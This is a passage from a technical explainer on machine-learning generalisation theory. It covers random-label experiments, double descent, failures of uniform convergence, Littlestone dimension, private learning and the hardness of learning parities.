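| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4% | 61.2% | 1.72 | 68.1% | 79.6% | 1.56 |

The gap in accuracy narrows in every row, from 30.2 to 13.5 percentage points for the base network on MNIST. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the bias of gradient training dominates when data are scarce and that the architecture matters more as data accumulate.

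Error ratios support this conclusion on Fashion-MNIST but not on MNIST. On the base MNIST network, random sampling makes 1.73 times as many errors as gradient descent with 30 images and 2.17 times as many with 600. Two methods that both approach 100% accuracy must end up close together, even if one keeps making twice as many errors. On Fashion-MNIST, the base network's accuracy under gradient descent was also about the same with 600 images as with 300, which helped random sampling catch up.

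The comparison with SGD is mixed as well. On MNIST, the error ratio falls from 1.62 to 1.37 for the base network, rises slightly for the deeper one and rises from 1.65 to 1.80 for the wider one. The ratio falls for all three networks on Fashion-MNIST. All six accuracy gaps with SGD narrow between 30 and 600 images, though three widen slightly between 300 and 600.

A guess among ten classes is right 10% of the time. On the base MNIST network with 600 images, random sampling gains 65 percentage points over chance, and gradient descent gains 78.5. The architecture and the data account for most of the performance here, and gradient descent makes roughly half as many errors as random sampling.

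This advantage does not seem to come from the randomness of SGD. Gradient descent on the full training set had higher average accuracy than SGD in 16 of the 18 comparisons. Small norms are not a sufficient explanation either, because all settings of a network whose weights are all −1 or +1 have the same norm.

Sample size may explain only part of the disagreement between the earlier studies. Pakman and colleagues describe their own samples as smaller than those of Yang and colleagues. But even with 600 images, random sampling was 12 to 14 points behind gradient descent on MNIST, so more data alone may not close the gap. The two teams also used different kinds of weights, and Yang and colleagues looked at settings with low training *loss*, a stricter condition than zero training error that could exclude many poor fits with small margins.

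Pakman and colleagues say that their networks are not meant to represent modern large-scale training. The largest had 151,862 binary weights, and none was trained on more than 600 images. The researchers also had to adapt their gradient methods to binary weights. Nobody has measured total volumes in this way for a large language model, so the claim that the architecture plays a growing role at that scale is an extrapolation.

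### What theorists have proved about width and depth

Buzaglo and colleagues use a finite-class argument to show that guess-and-check can generalise without gradient descent if a narrow network computes the true function. They estimate how narrow that network would have to be for their bound to match the error of real image classifiers. For ResNet-18, which has an error of about 30% on ImageNet, a perfect network with one-eighth as many channels in each layer and about 241,000 parameters would be enough. Nobody knows whether such a network exists, and they point out that no network has reached zero test error even on MNIST.

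Their bound also gets worse with width, although this does not prove that performance gets worse. In the earlier example, where a network with 10 hidden units computed the true function, about 2.4 million examples were enough with 1,000 hidden units. With 100,000 hidden units, the same calculation gives about 24 million, because every unneeded unit must have an outgoing weight of zero.

Alexander and colleagues studied matrix factorisation, in which the model is a product of matrices and the learner tries to recover a matrix from incomplete information. They proved that guess-and-check generalises worse as these models become wider, and they describe this as the first proof of a case in which it is inferior to gradient descent. However, guess-and-check generalises better as the models become deeper.

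A matrix with rows (1, 2) and (2, ?) illustrates the difference. If the true matrix has *rank one*, so that its rows are proportional, the missing entry is 4. When the model multiplies two random matrices with a very large shared dimension, each entry of the product is a sum of many independent terms, and the four entries are almost independent. Fitting the three known entries then gives almost no information about the fourth. By contrast, a product of many small random matrices is usually close to rank one, so most products that fit the known entries have a fourth entry near 4.

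Not all the experiments follow this pattern. In Peleg and Hein's experiments, greater width hardly affected guess-and-check, and greater depth made it worse. In those of Pakman and colleagues, greater width improved random sampling in five of the six comparisons, and greater depth had mixed effects. The bias of random sampling therefore depends on the kind of network and on the task, much as the bias of gradient descent depends on its starting point and step size.

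### When gradient training does worse

Some networks fit their training data quickly but do well on new data only after much longer training, a pattern known as *grokking*. It is common in modular arithmetic, for example when a network learns to add numbers and take the remainder after division by 97. Fan and colleagues extended training on such a task from 500 to 5,000 passes through the data. The training loss hardly changed, but test accuracy rose dramatically as gradient training moved the network into steadily smaller basins.

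*Is Grokking a Computational Glass Relaxation?* compares the delay to a liquid that cools too quickly and freezes into a disordered glass. Gradient-based training can trap a network in a solution that does not generalise, while typical parameter settings with equally low training loss generalise much better. These findings are compatible with those of Fan and colleagues if the solutions that generalise have small basins but are very numerous.

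*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) describes a difference that appeared only after training had succeeded. The networks had first learned modular arithmetic, some found by sampling in proportion to volume and others trained with AdamW, a widely used variant of gradient descent. They then had to memorise new, noisy data. The sampled networks kept about 95% accuracy on the original task, while the trained ones fell to about 75%. Both before and after the noise, the sampled networks' attention and feed-forward weight matrices had a higher effective rank, meaning that they used more independent directions.

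## Whether fitting random labels refutes the capacity view

The capacity view attributes a small generalisation gap to a limit on a class's ability to fit arbitrary labels. In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016) tested whether successful networks have such a limit. They gave a random label to each of the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and trained the networks on them. The labels are unrelated to the pictures, so no learner's expected accuracy on new images can exceed 10%.

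The random-label runs used the same training settings as the true-label runs, with explicit penalties turned off. On the true labels, all four networks in the table reached 100% training accuracy.

| Network | Parameters | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception (convolutional) | 1,649,402 | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
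| Small AlexNet (convolutional) | 1,387,786 | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers of 512 units | 1,735,178 | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One hidden layer of 512 units | 1,209,866 | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting true labels. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.2% of the random labels and classified 0.11% of new images correctly. When trained on true labels without explicit penalties, it classified 59.8% of new images correctly.

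In hindsight, the networks had more than enough capacity to fit the random labels. The random labels for CIFAR-10 contain about 166,000 bits, or 0.14 bits per parameter of the smallest network. Zhang and colleagues also proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and $2n+d$ weights can fit any labels on $n$ distinct $d$-dimensional inputs. For their CIFAR-10 images, cropped to 28 by 28 pixels with three colour channels, that is about 102,000 weights.

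The proof first projects all the inputs onto a line, in a direction that keeps them apart. Suppose three inputs land at 1, 2 and 3 and need the outputs 1, 0 and 1. Three units switch on at 0, 1 and 2, so each affects only the inputs beyond that point. An outgoing weight of 1 on the first unit gives the first output. A weight of −2 on the second then brings the next output down to 0, and a weight of 2 on the third brings the last output up to 1. The same procedure works for any number of inputs.

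### What the experiment rules out

The classes these networks define are clearly not small in the capacity view's sense. If a class with two labels can produce at least half of all labellings of 50,000 points, its VC dimension is at least 25,000 by the Sauer–Shelah lemma, and the ghost-sample bound is vacuous for a sample of that size. *Rademacher complexity*, a related measure, is how closely the best-matching function in the class agrees, on average, with random labels of +1 and −1. It reaches its maximum of 1 for a class that fits random labels perfectly, which makes the resulting bound useless.

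Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the set of functions training can reach is also too flexible, which answers a possible defence that training reaches only a small part of the class. Suppose that, with 50,000 examples, uniform convergence guaranteed that every function in this set had a training error within 10 percentage points of its true error. The guarantee would hold for any source of labels, including a random one. Every function has a true error of 90% on random labels, so its training error would have to be at least 80%, but the networks' training errors were close to zero.

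Adding explicit penalties doesn't make the explanation work either. Random cropping and a penalty on large weights raised the small Inception network's test accuracy only from 85.75% to 89.05%. They mattered more on ImageNet, but the large network still fitted about 91% of the random labels with two of the usual penalties turned on. The one exception was AlexNet, which a weight penalty did stop from fitting random labels on CIFAR-10.

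None of this contradicts the theorems. A network with too much capacity has no guarantee that covers every data source, but it may still do well on photographs. The experiment does refute the claim that these networks do well because their capacity is limited.

### Why noise puts a floor under the gap

A short argument, which Sterkenburg and colleagues also give, shows that the problem does not go away with more data. Suppose one papaya in ten tastes different from what its colour and softness predict. Then even the best function has a true error of $q = 10\%$. A learner that fits every label in the sample returns a function $\hat h$ with

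$$L_D(\hat h) - L_S(\hat h) = L_D(\hat h) - 0 \ge q.$$

The gap is at least 10 percentage points whether the sample has a thousand papayas or a billion, so no correct upper bound on it can be below 10 points. If uniform convergence held for the functions this learner returns, the gap would shrink to zero as the number of papayas grew, so it cannot hold for them.

Sterkenburg and colleagues call such bounds vacuous, which seems too strong, because knowing that the gap is at most 12 points would still be useful. Even with the floor, the learned function's true error could be 10.1%, almost as low as possible.

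When Zhang and colleagues randomised only some of the CIFAR-10 labels, the networks fitted the whole training set every time. Their test error rose gradually with the share of random labels, so they were still learning from the correct ones.

### Double descent

In 2019 Mikhail Belkin and colleagues found *double descent* in neural networks, decision trees and ensembles. As the hypothesis class grows, test error first falls and then rises, as textbooks predict. It peaks around the *interpolation threshold*, where the class is just large enough to fit the training data perfectly, and then falls again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. If capacity alone determined test error, the error should keep rising as a network grows past that threshold.

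For example, suppose the correct output in a regression problem is 0 everywhere, but noise has produced the training labels 0.1 at $x=1$ and −0.1 at $x=1.1$.

- A constant has one parameter. The best fit is 0, which is correct.
- A straight line has two parameters, just enough to fit both points. Its slope is −2, and at $x=0$ it predicts 2.1.
- Now add a private feature for each tenth from 0 to 2, equal to 1 at that input and 0 at all others, for a total of 23 parameters. Many settings fit both points. The one with the smallest norm, which gradient descent finds from zero, predicts 0.004 at $x=0$.

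At the threshold only one line fits, so the noise determines its slope. With 23 parameters, fitting the noise with the two private features takes less weight than tilting the line, and those features have no effect on other inputs.

Wilson reproduces double descent in a linear model with many weakly informative features and in a network trained on photographs, and traces it to 1989 work by Manfred Opper and others. How to interpret it is still disputed. Sterkenburg and colleagues cite a 2023 paper in which Alicia Curth and others found that, for several methods, the curve returns to the textbook shape if one counts *effective* parameters. That paper does not address deep networks.

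### Uniform convergence can fail even for good functions

The capacity view has one remaining defense against the random-label experiment. Training on true labels may reach far fewer functions than training on random ones, and uniform convergence might hold for that smaller set. *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning* (Nagarajan and Kolter, 2019) shows that this defense fails for some learning problems.

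They began with published bounds that use the size of the trained weights instead of the number of parameters. They trained five-layer networks on MNIST, updating the weights after every image. With ten times as much data, test error fell by a factor of about 2.7, but the bounds rose by a factor of nearly 5 because the weights moved further during training. The problem was less severe when each update used a larger batch of images.

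To find out whether a cleverer bound could succeed, they defined the tightest possible uniform convergence bound for a given algorithm and data source. They discarded a small fraction $\delta$ of unlucky samples and kept only the functions that training returns on the others. The bound is the largest difference between true error and training error over every pairing of a kept function with a kept sample.

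In their simplest example, each input has a signal part and a noise part. The signal part is $2yu$, where $y$ is the label, +1 or −1, and $u$ is a fixed vector of length $1/\sqrt m$, with $m$ the number of training examples. The noise part consists of $D$ random numbers, with $D$ much larger than $m$, and its squared length is about 32. A linear classifier starts with zero weights and adds $y$ times the input for each training example. Its signal weights end up as $2mu$, and its noise weights are the sum of the training noise vectors, each multiplied by its label.

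Multiplying the classifier's output by the correct label gives a score that is positive when the answer is right:

| Input | From the signal | From the noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A training example | 4 | about 32 | about 36 |
| A new example | 4 | about 0 | about 4 |
| A training example with its noise reversed | 4 | about −32 | about −28 |

The noise in a new example is almost at right angles to all the training noise, so it hardly affects the score. The classifier is therefore right on nearly all new data, but it misclassifies every example in a copy of its training set with the noise reversed.

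The reversed set is exactly as probable as the original, because the noise is symmetric around zero. If $\delta$ is at most 1/4, both the sample and its reversed set remain after the discarding for at least half of all samples. For nearly all of these, the function learned from the sample has a true error close to 0 but misclassifies every point in the reversed set. The tightest bound is therefore close to 1, even though every function it covers has a low true error.

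Nagarajan and Kolter found the same effect in a trained network. The two classes were points on two spheres in 1,000 dimensions, with radii of 1 and 1.1, and the network had 100,000 hidden units. Its test error fell steadily as the training set grew from about 4,000 to 65,000 points. They then moved every training point to the other sphere and switched its label, which gives a dataset as likely as the original, and the network misclassified every point. They conjecture that deep networks in general learn a boundary that is simple on a large scale, with tiny distortions around the training points.

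This is an existence proof, so it does not show that uniform convergence fails for any particular image classifier or cover training with an explicit penalty. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) explains why the result is consistent with the fundamental theorem. Uniform convergence is necessary for learning from every possible source, but it may be unable to explain why one algorithm does well on one source.

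Nagarajan and Kolter also show that PAC-Bayes bounds are nearly vacuous in the linear example, which matters for the code-length view. Setting the noise weights to zero would give a classifier with few parameters and a good bound, but that bound does not apply to the original classifier.

### Whether generalisation needed rethinking

Wilson agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not explain these results, but denies that the results required a new theory. A polynomial of degree 150, penalised like the earlier one of degree 15, can fit pure noise as well as simple patterns. A Gaussian process can fit CIFAR-10 with some labels altered and make no training errors, and its test accuracy falls gradually as more labels are altered, just as it did for the networks of Zhang and colleagues. The behaviour is therefore not unique to neural networks. Wilson adds that bounds weighted by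 a prior, such as the countable-hypothesis bound, had applied to it for decades, since they do not become looser merely because a class contains functions that fit noise.

In a 2021 sequel, Zhang's team proposed that any explanation of generalisation must distinguish training on natural labels from training on random ones. Prior-weighted bounds do this, because a network that has memorised random labels has a long description.

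The bounds do less well on a mixture of signal and noise. Suppose the labels are binary and noise flips 10% of them. Given the inputs, a function that fits all $m$ training labels encodes them. By Shannon's source coding theorem, this takes at least $0.469m$ bits on average for any code. The countable-hypothesis bound on the function's error is then at least 40%. The sharper PAC-Bayes bound for functions without training errors still cannot go much below 28%, though the true error may be close to 10%. Both bounds correctly rise with the noise, but they cannot explain why fitting the noise does so little harm.

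Sterkenburg and colleagues have a more basic objection to most of the newer explanations, in which they find three steps: training prefers certain functions among those that fit, this preference is for simplicity, and simplicity is good for generalisation. Classical theorems connect a simple *class* with a small gap, but Sterkenburg and colleagues know of no comparable theorem for the simplicity of an individual function. They argue that the name "Occam's razor" makes a substantive assumption about the data look like a familiar principle of method.

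They also stress that a function's simplicity depends on how one encodes it. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a linear method that fitted MNIST perfectly with the smallest possible norm had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a standard transformation of the images, the error fell to 0.6% but the norm rose to 390, so the better solution was less simple as measured by norm.

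We can test both positions on the three-input unit. The earlier prior favoured the unit's 47 functions, so majority had a smaller penalty than parity. Suppose a new prior instead favours the 47 functions we get by reversing the output of each original function wherever parity is 1. "Always 0" becomes parity, so the new prior favours parity and no longer favours majority. Their penalties swap, and the bound is as valid as before.

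Wilson is right that the theorem assumes nothing about the world except that the data are drawn independently from one source. Sterkenburg and colleagues understate the existing results, because the countable-hypothesis bound does relate a property of an individual function to its generalization gap. They discuss such bounds in a footnote and reply that the bounds are tight only when the functions that fit the data are compressible under the prior. Similarly, a small class yields a good function only when the class suits the problem.

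A small class guarantees a small gap before training begins, whichever function the learner returns. A prior-weighted bound depends on the weight of the returned function, so it gives a number only after training. To predict that a network will do well on the next dataset, one must also expect that dataset to have a short description in the same code. The theorem does not justify this expectation, so the objection is correct on this point.

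Sterkenburg and colleagues consider where the assumption might come from. The world itself could be simple, or people could collect and organise data in ways that leave simple patterns in it. A third possibility is to justify it separately for each domain. They endorse none of these answers.

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, show that a preference for short descriptions can lead to quite different functions depending on the number of examples. They treat a network as if it minimised the length of its description plus the extra bits needed to encode the labels. Suppose a rule based on colour takes 100 bits to describe and needs 0.3 extra bits per example, while one based on shape takes 1,000 bits and needs 0.1. Colour then gives the shorter total up to 4,500 examples, and shape does after that.

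In one experiment, networks were trained to tell small handwritten digits from large ones in images where colour was a simple but unreliable clue and a watermark was a more complicated clue tied to each image's source. The networks' reliance on each clue changed with the amount of data as the theory predicted. More data can move a network from relying on colour to relying on the digit's shape, and still more can move it on to the watermark. The preference for short descriptions is the same throughout, but it favours the rule that would work on images from other sources only when the amount of data is in the middle range.

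### Learning a rule and its exceptions

Many tasks require a learner to fit labels that break the general rule. English verbs mostly form the past tense with "-ed", but a speaker also has to know "went". *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks* (Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová, 2026) analyses a model of such tasks that is exactly solvable in the high-dimensional limit.

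Each input consists of $d$ random numbers. With probability $1-\varepsilon$ its label follows a fixed linear rule, and with probability $\varepsilon$ the label is a coin toss, called a fact. The data do not mark which labels are facts, so they look like a linear rule with ordinary label noise. But the trained function must apply the rule to new inputs and also reproduce the facts it has seen.

A perceptron cannot both learn the rule and fit the facts. With the rule's exact weights it gets half of the facts wrong, and changing the weights to fit the facts makes them wrong for the rule. *Kernel regression* has more capacity. It bases each prediction on a measure of similarity between the new input and every training input. In many dimensions, two random inputs are almost at right angles, so only two properties of the similarity measure matter. One is the strength of its linear part, $\mu_1^2$.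 The other, $\mu_\star^2$, is the extra similarity an input has only with itself, and it works like the private features in the regression example.

For squared error, the explicit penalty $\lambda$ that is best for learning the rule satisfies

$$\lambda + \mu_\star^2 = \mu_1^2\left(\frac{\pi}{2(1-\varepsilon)^2} - 1\right),$$

or is zero if $\mu_\star^2$ alone exceeds the right-hand side. Spare capacity and an explicit penalty can therefore replace each other. When 10% of the labels are facts, the right-hand side is $0.94\mu_1^2$. If $\mu_\star^2$ has exactly this value, no penalty is necessary, and one function recalls every fact while learning the rule as well as any kernel of this kind can. With less spare capacity, the best penalty sacrifices some facts. With more, the learner recalls all the facts but learns the rule less well. The kernel that corresponds to a very wide network of random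 ReLU units has a ratio $\mu_\star^2/\mu_1^2$ of 0.36, and an S-shaped unit gives only 0.09.

With 2.2 examples per dimension, the best of these kernels gets the rule wrong on 20.8% of new inputs, against a theoretical optimum of 20.1%. Farné and colleagues, in a paper since published in *Physical Review X*, also show that the error on the rule tends to zero as data accumulate, even when the learner memorises every fact. But its error on fresh labels from the same source cannot fall below 5%, because one label in 20 contradicts the rule, so the generalisation gap stays above 5% even as the learner approaches the rule.

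The spare capacity is harmless here because the kernel's main bias, toward linear functions, matches the rule. If the label instead depended on whether the first two numbers had the same sign, the rule would have no linear part, and with a sample of this size the same kernel would fit every training label but do no better than chance on new inputs.

Memorising also slows learning of the rule. With squared error, 100 times as much data reduces the error on the rule by a factor of 10, compared with 100 for the theoretical optimum. Farné and colleagues leave open whether any network can reach the faster rate and still recall the facts. Saravanan's *Bayes-Optimal Coexistence via Fact Localizability in Trainable-Feature Decoder-Only Transformers* gives conditions under which a transformer that learns its own features can both recall rare facts exactly and use the rule optimally.

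Farné and colleagues also built a version of the task from CIFAR-10, in which the rule was to distinguish cats from dogs and the facts were random labels on images of cars. Kernels with fixed features showed a similar tradeoff between learning the rule and memorizing the facts. Deeper networks that learned their own features still recalled the facts and did better on new images of cats and dogs.

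## Classes of equal size that are not equally learnable

The finite-class bound depends only on the number of functions, so it gives the same guarantee for any two classes of the same size. But one class may require many more examples than the other or lead to many more mistakes, and a training method that works on one may fail on the other. Pairs of classes that match on one or more measures but differ in learnability show what those measures leave out.

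### Sixteen functions on fifteen points

Take fifteen papayas, numbered 1 to 15 in order of softness, and three classes that each contain exactly 16 functions.

- *Thresholds*: the function with cutoff $t$ gives label 1 to every papaya numbered above $t$ and 0 to the rest, for $t = 0, 1, \ldots, 15$.
- *Single points*: fifteen functions give label 1 to one papaya each, and the last gives label 1 to none.
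- *Free labels*: papayas 1 to 4 can have any labels, and the other eleven always have label 0, which makes $2^4 = 16$ functions.

The thresholds have VC dimension 1, as before. The single points also have VC dimension 1, because no function gives label 1 to two papayas. The free labels have VC dimension 4, because they shatter four papayas and shattering five would take 32 functions, more than the class has.

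With $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the finite-class bound gives 148 random examples for all three classes. A learner for thresholds needs fewer if it gives label 1 only to papayas at or above the lowest-numbered one that had label 1 in the sample. Its true error exceeds 5% only if the sample misses a stretch just above the true cutoff with more than 5% of the probability. With $m$ examples, the chance of that is less than $0.95^m$, which falls below 1% at $m = 90$. For single points, the learner can return "always 0" until it sees a 1, and the same calculation gives 90.

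For the free labels, suppose the learner remembers the labels it has seen and predicts 0 elsewhere. It fails only if the sample misses some subset of the four papayas whose total probability is more than 5%. We need to consider only the subsets that contain no smaller subset of this kind. There are at most six of them, because at most six subsets of a four-element set can be chosen so that none contains another. The probability of failure is therefore at most $6 \times 0.95^m$ by the union bound, and 125 examples are enough.

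The difference grows as the classes get larger. With $2^{100}$ functions each, the thresholds and the single points still need only 90 examples, while the finite-class bound gives about 1,480. For the class with 100 free labels, suppose the source spreads 27% of its probability evenly over the 100 free points and puts the rest on a point with a fixed label. Every learner's true error, averaged over the possible labellings, then stays above 5% until the learner has about 370 examples.

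### Mistakes when examples arrive one at a time

Now suppose the learner sees one papaya at a time, predicts its label and then finds out the correct one. An opponent chooses the papayas and the labels, but some function in the class must fit them all. The *Littlestone dimension*, which Nick Littlestone introduced in 1988, is the number of mistakes the opponent can force on the best learner.

*Littlestone Dimension and Its Dual* (Hatami and Lalov, 2026) defines the Littlestone dimension using a binary tree. Each branching point is an input, and its two branches are the labels 0 and 1. For every path from top to bottom, the class must contain a function that assigns the labels on that path. The dimension is the depth of the deepest complete tree that meets this condition. The opponent forces one mistake per level by walking down the tree and always declaring the label that the learner did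 not predict.

No opponent can force more mistakes than this. Any input splits the remaining functions into two groups by the label they give it. If the remaining functions have dimension $d$, the two groups cannot both have dimension $d$, because joining their trees under that input would make a tree of depth $d+1$. A learner that always predicts the label of the group with the higher dimension therefore reduces the dimension by at least 1 with every mistake.

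A tree of depth $d$ needs $2^d$ functions, so no class of 16 functions has a Littlestone dimension above 4. The dimension is also at least the VC dimension, because the opponent can ask about the shattered points in turn. The free labels therefore have Littlestone dimension 4. For thresholds, the opponent asks about papaya 8, which eight functions label 0 and eight label 1, then about 4 or 12, and so on, which forces four mistakes. For single points, the learner predicts 0 until its first mistake, which reveals the function.

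| Class of 16 functions | VC dimension | Littlestone dimension | Random examples that are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | 1 | 4 | 90 |
| Single points | 1 | 1 | 90 |
| Free labels | 4 | 4 | 125 |

Thresholds are as easy as single points when the examples are random, but as hard as free labels when an opponent chooses them.

When the inputs are all the numbers between 0 and 1, both classes are infinite, and each has a single parameter and a VC dimension of 1 (the sine family also has one parameter, but its VC dimension is infinite). The class of single points still has a Littlestone dimension of 1. With thresholds, the opponent asks about 1/2, then about 1/4 or 3/4, and keeps halving the interval that contains the cutoff. That interval always contains more possible cutoffs, so the number of mistakes has no limit, even though 90 random examples are still enough.

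*Private PAC learning implies finite Littlestone dimension* (Alon, Livni and colleagues, 2018) restates a theorem from mathematical logic by Saharon Shelah. The theorem implies that a class has infinite Littlestone dimension exactly when, for every $k$, it has $k$ functions that behave like thresholds on some $k$ inputs. Linear classifiers with real-valued inputs behave like thresholds along any line, so their Littlestone dimension is infinite.

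### Learning without revealing an example

The Littlestone dimension also determines which classes a learner can learn while protecting the people in its data. Suppose the training sample consists of medical records. *Differential privacy* requires that replacing one record hardly changes what a randomised learner $A$ returns. If samples $S$ and $S'$ differ in one example, every set $E$ of possible outputs must satisfy

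$$P(A(S) \in E) \le e^{\eta}\,P(A(S') \in E) + \kappa,$$

where $\eta$ is a small constant such as 0.1 and $\kappa$ is far below $1/m$.

A class can be learned privately if and only if its Littlestone dimension is finite. Alon, Livni and colleagues proved that a finite dimension is necessary, and Bun, Livni and Moran proved in *An Equivalence Between Private Classification and Online Prediction* (2020) that it is sufficient. Real-valued thresholds have infinite Littlestone dimension, so no number of examples is enough to learn them privately from every source.

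A threshold learner has to switch from predicting 0 to predicting 1 near the cutoff, and where it switches can reveal the examples on either side. Alon, Livni and colleagues show that, on some large set of inputs, the learner's probability of predicting 1 depends only on how many examples lie below the input. At some example this probability jumps by at least a constant multiple of $1/m$. Moving that example moves the jump, but privacy requires the learner's output to stay nearly the same. Both can hold only if the set of inputs is not too large for the sample.

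For thresholds on $n$ points, they conclude that $m$ must be at least a constant multiple of $\log^* n$, the number of times one must take the base-2 logarithm to bring $n$ down to 1 or less. The value of $\log^* n$ is 3 for $n = 16$ and only 5 for $n = 2^{65{,}536}$, so the minimum grows without limit, but extremely slowly.

The proof that a finite Littlestone dimension $d$ is sufficient for private learning starts from a learner that makes at most $d$ mistakes. Bun and colleagues run it on random samples. If it makes all $d$ mistakes, it must have found the true function, because otherwise one more example could force another mistake. If it usually makes fewer, they compare what it learned from two samples, choose an input on which the results disagree, and add that input to both samples with a guessed label. This forces a further mistake in one of the two runs. Repeating the process produces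 a learner that returns the same function from independent samples with a noticeable probability. Because many separate groups of records lead to that function, it reveals little about any one record.

Their method needed a number of examples doubly exponential in $d$. *Nearly Linear Private Learning of Littlestone Classes* (2026) reduces the number to the order of $d\log d$.

Classes with the same VC dimension and the same Littlestone dimension can still require different numbers of examples for private learning. Dharangutte and Sanyal (2026), in *New Lower Bounds for Private PAC Learning*, construct such pairs for any VC dimension $v$ and any Littlestone dimension $D \ge v$. In one class, the inputs form $v$ separate rows, and each function has an independent cutoff in every row. In the other, each function uses only one component, either a set of free labels or a row with a cutoff. Ignoring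 smaller factors, private learning takes about $v\log^*(D/v)$ examples for the first class and $v + \log^* D$ for the second, because the examples needed to find several independent cutoffs add up. Therefore, no formula that uses only $v$ and $D$ can give the right number for every class. The practical difference is small because $\log^*$ grows very slowly.

### Parities against conjunctions

The classes of monotone conjunctions and parities score the same on all these measures. Each class contains one function of $n$ binary inputs for each subset $T$ of the inputs. A *monotone conjunction* outputs 1 when every input in $T$ is 1, and a *parity* outputs 1 when an odd number of the inputs in $T$ are 1.

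Each class has $2^n$ functions. Parities shatter the $n$ inputs that contain a single 1, since the label is 1 exactly when the position of that 1 is in $T$. Conjunctions shatter the $n$ inputs that contain a single 0, since the label is 0 exactly when the position of that 0 is in $T$. Both classes therefore have VC dimension $n$. The Littlestone dimension lies between the VC dimension and $\log_2|H|$, which is also $n$, so both classes have Littlestone dimension $n$ as well.

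Parities and conjunctions are both easy to learn from clean examples. For parities, Gaussian elimination finds one that fits the examples. If each example has 100 input bits drawn uniformly at random, the probability that only one parity fits 110 examples is above 99.9%. For conjunctions, the learner starts with all the variables and crosses out any that is 0 in an example labeled 1.

The difference appears when the learner can use only averages. In 1993 Michael Kearns introduced *statistical queries*, in which a learner never sees individual examples. In the definition given in *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026), the learner specifies a tolerance $\tau$ and a quantity with values between 0 and 1, and receives some number within $\tau$ of the quantity's average under the source.

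Conjunctions remain easy. For each variable $x_i$, the learner asks for the probability that $x_i$ is 0 while the label is 1, which is zero if $x_i$ is in the true conjunction. The learner sets the query tolerance to $\tau = \varepsilon/(2n)$ and keeps every variable for which the answer is at most $\tau$. This keeps all the correct variables, and each wrong one kept causes an error with probability at most $\varepsilon/n$, so the total error is at most $\varepsilon$. For 100 variables and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this takes 100 queries with a tolerance of 0.00025.

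### Why averages do not find a parity

Let the inputs be uniform, and write the labels as $+1$ and $-1$, so that the parity of $T$ becomes a function $\chi_T(x)$. Since $y$ has only two values, any query has the form $a(x) + y\,b(x)$, with $b$ between $-1/2$ and $1/2$. Its average is

$$E[a(x)] + E[b(x)\,\chi_T(x)].$$

The first term is the same for every parity. Two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so their correlation is zero and they act like perpendicular directions. A version of Pythagoras's theorem then gives

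$$\sum_T E[b(x)\,\chi_T(x)]^2 = E[b(x)^2] \le \tfrac14.$$

At most $1/(4\tau^2)$ parities can therefore change the average by more than $\tau$. For all the others, $E[a(x)]$ is an acceptable answer, and it contains no information about $T$.

With $\tau = 0.001$, roughly the accuracy of an average over a million examples, one query rules out at most 250,000 parities. There are about $1.3\times10^{30}$ parities of 100 inputs, so ruling out all but one can take $5\times10^{24}$ queries. A small enough subset is still easy to find. If the learner knows that $T$ has two members, it can test the correlation with each of the 4,950 candidates.

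Each component of a network's gradient is an average, over the data, of a quantity calculated from one input and its label, so after rescaling it is also a statistical query. *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018) concludes from this that gradient methods with approximate gradients cannot learn the class of parities. The gradient is nearly the same for almost every $T$, so it does not indicate which $T$ is correct. The argument applies to any network architecture, even one that can represent every parity.

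*Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (2017) describes an early experiment in which a network was trained to learn a randomly chosen parity of $n$ inputs. The network had one hidden layer of $10n$ ReLU units, enough to represent any such parity. With about 30 inputs, it did no better than chance after training for a reasonable time.

This argument applies to an unknown parity, while Shoshani and Shamir's theorem applies to a fixed one. Neither shows that every form of gradient training fails. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020) proves that SGD can learn parities in polynomial time if the batches are small enough and the starting weights are specially designed, which can be done without knowing the parity. The gradient from a very small batch reveals information about individual examples that averaging over a large batch hides.

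### Learning with limited computation

Kearns wanted methods that tolerate wrong labels. If each label flips independently with probability $q < 1/2$, the part of an average that depends on the label shrinks by a factor of $1-2q$, which the learner can correct for. Conjunctions therefore remain efficiently learnable. Gaussian elimination fails because it requires every equation to be correct. With 1,000 inputs and 10% noise, the chance that 1,000 given examples all have the right labels is about 2 in $10^{46}$.

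The examples still contain enough information to find the parity, but nobody knows how to do so efficiently. The best known method takes time $2^{O(n/\log n)}$, according to the survey *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025). Learnability in the sense of the fundamental theorem depends only on the number of examples needed, not on running time.

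Classes of short logical formulas can differ greatly in how hard they are to learn. If every formula in a class can be written in 10,000 bits, about 139,000 examples are enough to learn it with $\varepsilon = 0.05$ and $\delta = 0.01$ by trying the formulas one after another, but that search could take $2^{10{,}000}$ steps. *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* (2026) classifies formulas by the logical operations they use. Efficient methods exist for conjunctions, disjunctions, parities and a few simpler cases. For every other set of operations, an efficient learner would contradict cryptographic assumptions, even if it could query the labels of inputs of its choice.

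Such results are only as secure as their assumptions, and 2026 weakened others besides the exponential time hypothesis. The position at the beginning of December was as follows:

- **Statistical queries.** The lower bound for parities needs no unproved assumption, so it stands.
- **Parity with noise.** *Fitting and Learning Basis-Restricted Propositional Formulas* still lists a polynomial-time method as an open problem. Aggarwal, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-case Hardness for Low-Noise LPN*, call the problem's hardness a foundational assumption of cryptography.
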